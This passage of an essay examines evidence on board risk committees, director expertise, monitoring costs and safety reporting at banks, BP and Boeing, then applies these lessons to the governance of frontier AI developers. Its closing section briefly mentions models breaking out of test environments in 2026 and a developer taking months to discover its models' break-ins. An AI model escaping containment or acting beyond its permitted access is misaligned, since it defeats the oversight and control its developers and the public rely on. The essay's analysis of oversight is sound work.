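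Whether a risk committee makes a company safer may depend on why the board created it. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) followed American banks from 2003 to 2018. Large banks that created a committee only after a law requiring one passed were no less risky afterwards. Banks that had created one earlier, by choice, had smaller losses on their worst days, though their share prices were more volatile overall. They also had fewer bad loans when more of the committee's members had risk expertise. But boards that choose to create a risk committee may already care more about risk, so the committee could reflect that attitude rather than make the bank safer.

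Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the risk committee chairs of 14 banks, who described regular contact with the chief risk officer without the chief executive present. A safety committee needs this kind of independent channel. However, the wider group of 19 chairs they interviewed at financial companies said that regulatory matters took up about 54% of meeting time on average. These chairs rated how often they disagreed with management about risk policy at an average of 1.7, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (the maximum). The low score could mean that their managers were sensible or that the committees were too easily satisfied. The chairs also had reason to describe their own work favourably.

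These findings suggest that if a developer sets up a safety committee only because it signed the White House Accord, the committee may spend its time demonstrating compliance.

Two other studies are more encouraging. *Risk governance* (Gontarek and Belghitar, 2018) found that American banks performed better and had smaller extreme losses if their boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept. This is some support for written limits on the chief executive, although better-run banks may have adopted such practices sooner. *The Carrot and the Stick* looked at banks that the US government had rescued. If a bank missed six dividend payments to the Treasury, the Treasury could appoint directors to its board. An unusual number of banks stopped at five missed payments, which suggests that managers expected those directors to make a difference. Where the Treasury appointed directors,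 banks performed better and paid their chief executives less. However, these were troubled banks, and the results concern their finances rather than accidents.

### Experts who favoured more risk

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. Many people blamed the crisis on bank directors who didn't understand finance, which would predict the opposite.

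Their earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covered between 193 and 322 institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. It counted directors as financial experts if they worked at a financial institution, had a finance job elsewhere, taught a subject such as finance or accounting, or invested professionally. About a quarter of the institutions had no such expert among their independent directors. Large banks with more independent experts held less capital to absorb losses. Their shares did better in 2006, when taking risks was profitable, and worse in 2007 and 2008.

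Minton and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts may be more comfortable with complicated products because they know them well, or they may understand better than other directors that shareholders can gain from risk. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, of which $95 is borrowed and $5 belongs to shareholders. It can take a gamble with equal chances of gaining $10 and losing $20, which loses $5 on average. But the shareholders can lose only their $5, so they gain $2.50 on average, while lenders or taxpayers cover the rest of any loss. A director who works for shareholders and understands this has a reason to approve the gamble.

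The study doesn't prove that experts caused the extra risk. Banks that already wanted to take risks may have recruited people who understood them, and might have done worse without those experts. The study looked for signs that powerful chief executives had picked experts to approve a risky strategy, and found none.

In Germany, by contrast, banks with more competent supervisory boards tended to have smaller losses in the crisis. Hau and Thum found this in a study of 593 board members at the 29 largest banks, and they review later research in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (2024). State-owned banks tended to have both less experienced boards and larger losses, but they also differed from private banks in many other ways, so board experience may not explain the difference in losses. Results also depend on how expertise is defined. Minton and colleagues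 mention a study that counted directors' years in banking and got very different results from theirs.

A board still needs someone who can understand safety reports, but the bank studies give reason to doubt that an expert will also be cautious. Machine-learning researchers may enjoy building powerful systems, own shares in the company or be used to dangers that would alarm an outsider. Boards should therefore ask candidates what they would refuse to approve as well as what they know. An expert who must put a safety mission ahead of shareholders, as OpenAI's directors must on safety matters, has less reason to behave like the bankers in those studies.

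### The cost of watching closely

*The costs of intense board monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) examines listed American companies in which most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main monitoring committees (audit, pay and nominations). These boards monitored better. They were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results, they overpaid less, and their companies manipulated reported earnings less.

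Faleye and colleagues found that boards whose directors did more committee work monitored managers better but gave weaker strategic advice, and that their companies innovated less and focused more on the short term. By their account, this cost shareholders more than the better monitoring gained them, especially at companies that were complex or depended on innovation. Directors may have been too busy monitoring to advise, or managers may have told them less, as Adams and Ferreira's theory predicts. The problems may also have come first and led companies to give their directors more committee work.

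Frontier developers are complex and innovative, so the cost to their shareholders could be high. But the study measured value to shareholders, and imposing a delay that costs them money may be a safety committee's job. The short-term focus is a greater concern, because a chief executive worried about the next board meeting may neglect safety research that takes years. None of the three committees in the study dealt with safety, so a developer could avoid some of the problem by assigning safety oversight to directors who don't already sit on those committees.

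### Independent directors and workplace injuries

Studies of workplace injuries measure safety more directly. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (Guo and Wang, 2024) examines a 2003 rule change that forced companies listed in New York to have mostly independent boards. It compares companies that had to change their boards with those that already complied. Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say* reports that injuries and illnesses fell by 9% to 10% more at the companies that had to change, based on almost 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces. Legal Dive adds that these companies became 17% less likely to break federal safety standards.

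Guo and Wang found two likely reasons: the companies spent more on safety and more often tied the chief executive's pay to it. Pay targets can also tempt managers to hide injuries, but that wouldn't easily explain the fall in violations. A bigger doubt is that the companies forced to change started with nearly 4.4 more cases a year per 100 full-time workers. They had more room to improve, and unusually high rates often fall on their own. Even so, this is probably the best evidence that changing a board can make a company safer.

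Other findings are weaker. SafeWork NSW's *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders phase 1 report* found better safety outcomes at large Australian companies whose boards had a social responsibility committee, but those companies may already have cared more about safety. A study of 266 companies, covered by TUN's *Female Leadership on Corporate Boards Boosts Workplace Safety*, linked women directors to fewer accidents, especially when they held powerful committee posts. One of the researchers thinks those posts made the women more comfortable speaking up.

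Hardly anyone has studied how a board's work affects workplace safety. Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety* (2021) and found a "total lack of research" on the basic mechanisms. Two well-documented disasters provide some of the missing evidence.

### BP and the wrong number

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

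The refinery had reported its lowest injury rate ever the year before, according to the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents. Injury rates mainly reflect personal safety, such as preventing falls and cuts. They are a poor measure of process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the pipes and tanks. If a refinery's yearly chance of a major explosion rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, its injury rate would look the same in 49 years out of 50.

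In January 2007, an independent panel set up by BP and led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported that the company had used injury rates as its main measure of process safety at its American refineries, and that this had distorted its view of the danger. BP's directors had monitored safety through managers' presentations. The company's safety systems worked much less well than it thought, and the panel said the board hadn't made sure managers put an effective system in place.

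BP's board already had a committee whose work included safety, so having a committee wasn't enough. The injury figures were real and improving, but they measured the wrong risk, so the panel's account doesn't depend on managers lying.

Better evidence existed inside the refinery. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed its staff told the site's managers that workers were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophe. Three people had died in accidents there in 2004. A director wouldn't have needed to understand refining to see that these facts didn't fit a record low injury rate.

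The Baker panel told the board to appoint an independent monitor for at least five years, and BP chose a member of the panel, whose job covered the American refineries. In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. Managers from BP and the rig's owner were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss work.

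### What Boeing's directors heard between the crashes

In both 737 MAX crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave it a false reading. In 2017, Boeing engineers had found that a related alert, meant to tell pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, didn't work on most of the planes. They decided this wasn't a safety issue and planned to fix it in a later update. Boeing said in 2019 that its senior leaders had learned of the problem only after the first crash. As with Heron's nine runs, specialists had settled a question that turned out to matter, and hadn't thought anyone above them needed to know.

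The first crash was on 29 October 2018. The shareholders who later sued Boeing's directors obtained emails and board papers, which give this account of the following months:

1. In November the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured directors by email that the aircraft was safe, and disputed press reports that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS.
2. On 23 November he held a call for the board, which directors could choose whether to join. It was their first discussion of the crash as a group.
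3. In mid-December the board took up the crash at a regular meeting for the first time.
4. In February 2019 the directors decided to put off any investigation of their own, at least until the official ones had finished.
5. On 10 March the second aircraft crashed.

In December 2018 America's aviation regulator estimated that, without a fix, Boeing's 737 MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. This estimate became public a year later. Boeing's directors couldn't have checked the plane's software themselves, but they could have asked how likely the regulator thought another crash was. They could also have hired their own engineers in November 2018. Instead they relied mostly on the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, whose company would lose billions if airlines stopped flying the plane.

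In 2019, after the second crash, Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. The company set up a central safety organisation whose head reported partly to that committee. Boeing's engineers began reporting to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of each business. The board also separated the jobs of chair and chief executive, and dismissed Muilenburg that December. In the later settlement with shareholders, Boeing agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety and an ombudsman for staff who certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

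In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX in flight, but nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts were missing after repair work at Boeing's factory. The next month, a group of experts that the regulator had appointed before the accident reported that Boeing's senior managers and other staff saw the company's safety culture very differently. Some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had built new channels to the board, but staff didn't fully trust the company's reporting system.

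Nobody can count the accidents that the reforms at BP and Boeing prevented, but each company's next serious accident came from a part of its work that the reforms had not focused on. BP had concentrated on its refineries, and the accident happened on a drilling rig. Boeing had mostly changed how it designed aircraft and made engineering decisions, and the fault came from the factory.

### How much of this applies to AI developers?

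The lesson from Texas City applies more strongly to AI because developers have no settled measures of safety. The oil industry published a standard for counting leaks and near misses in 2010, five years after the explosion, but frontier developers have nothing as well established. Their test scores, like BP's injury rate, are frequent and easy to present but may measure the wrong danger. A model's score on a hacking test doesn't show whether the test environment can contain the model, and containment failed in the break-ins of 2026. A director could ask whether the company's main safety figures looked fine the day before its worst incident, because if they did, the board needs different ones.

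AI accidents can harm people outside the company, so the bank experts' apparent willingness to take risks is more alarming at AI developers, and the cost of intense monitoring to shareholders matters less.

The statistical results are harder to apply to AI developers, because they have had few accidents. Bank risk officers could learn what to look for from decades of loan losses, while a developer's head of safety has only a few years of incidents to study, involving models that the company may already have replaced. The benefits that Ellul and Yerramilli found could therefore be smaller in AI, at least until companies can measure danger better. They could also be larger if the risks are greater and developers have missed easy improvements.

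Rapid change probably weakens the case for expert directors more than the case for strong safety staff. A part-time director's knowledge of models can go out of date within a year, while the staff keep learning as they work. Rapid change also makes it riskier to fix mainly the last failure, as BP and Boeing did. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cut its models off from the internet during training. That deals with one route, and its Safety and Security Committee should now ask about routes nobody has used yet.

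AI developers have the advantage that their tests can leave a complete written record, which refinery operators and factory workers seldom leave. An investigator can reread all 200 of Heron's transcripts, for example. But the records help only if somebody reads them, and Anthropic took up to four months to find its models' break-ins.

The bank research also suggests two things any director can check, which are how senior the head of safety is and whether that person has another job. OpenAI's safety teams report to a vice president who also runs research. A bank with a similar arrangement would have scored lower in Ellul and Yerramilli's scoring, though that doesn't prove that her judgement suffers.
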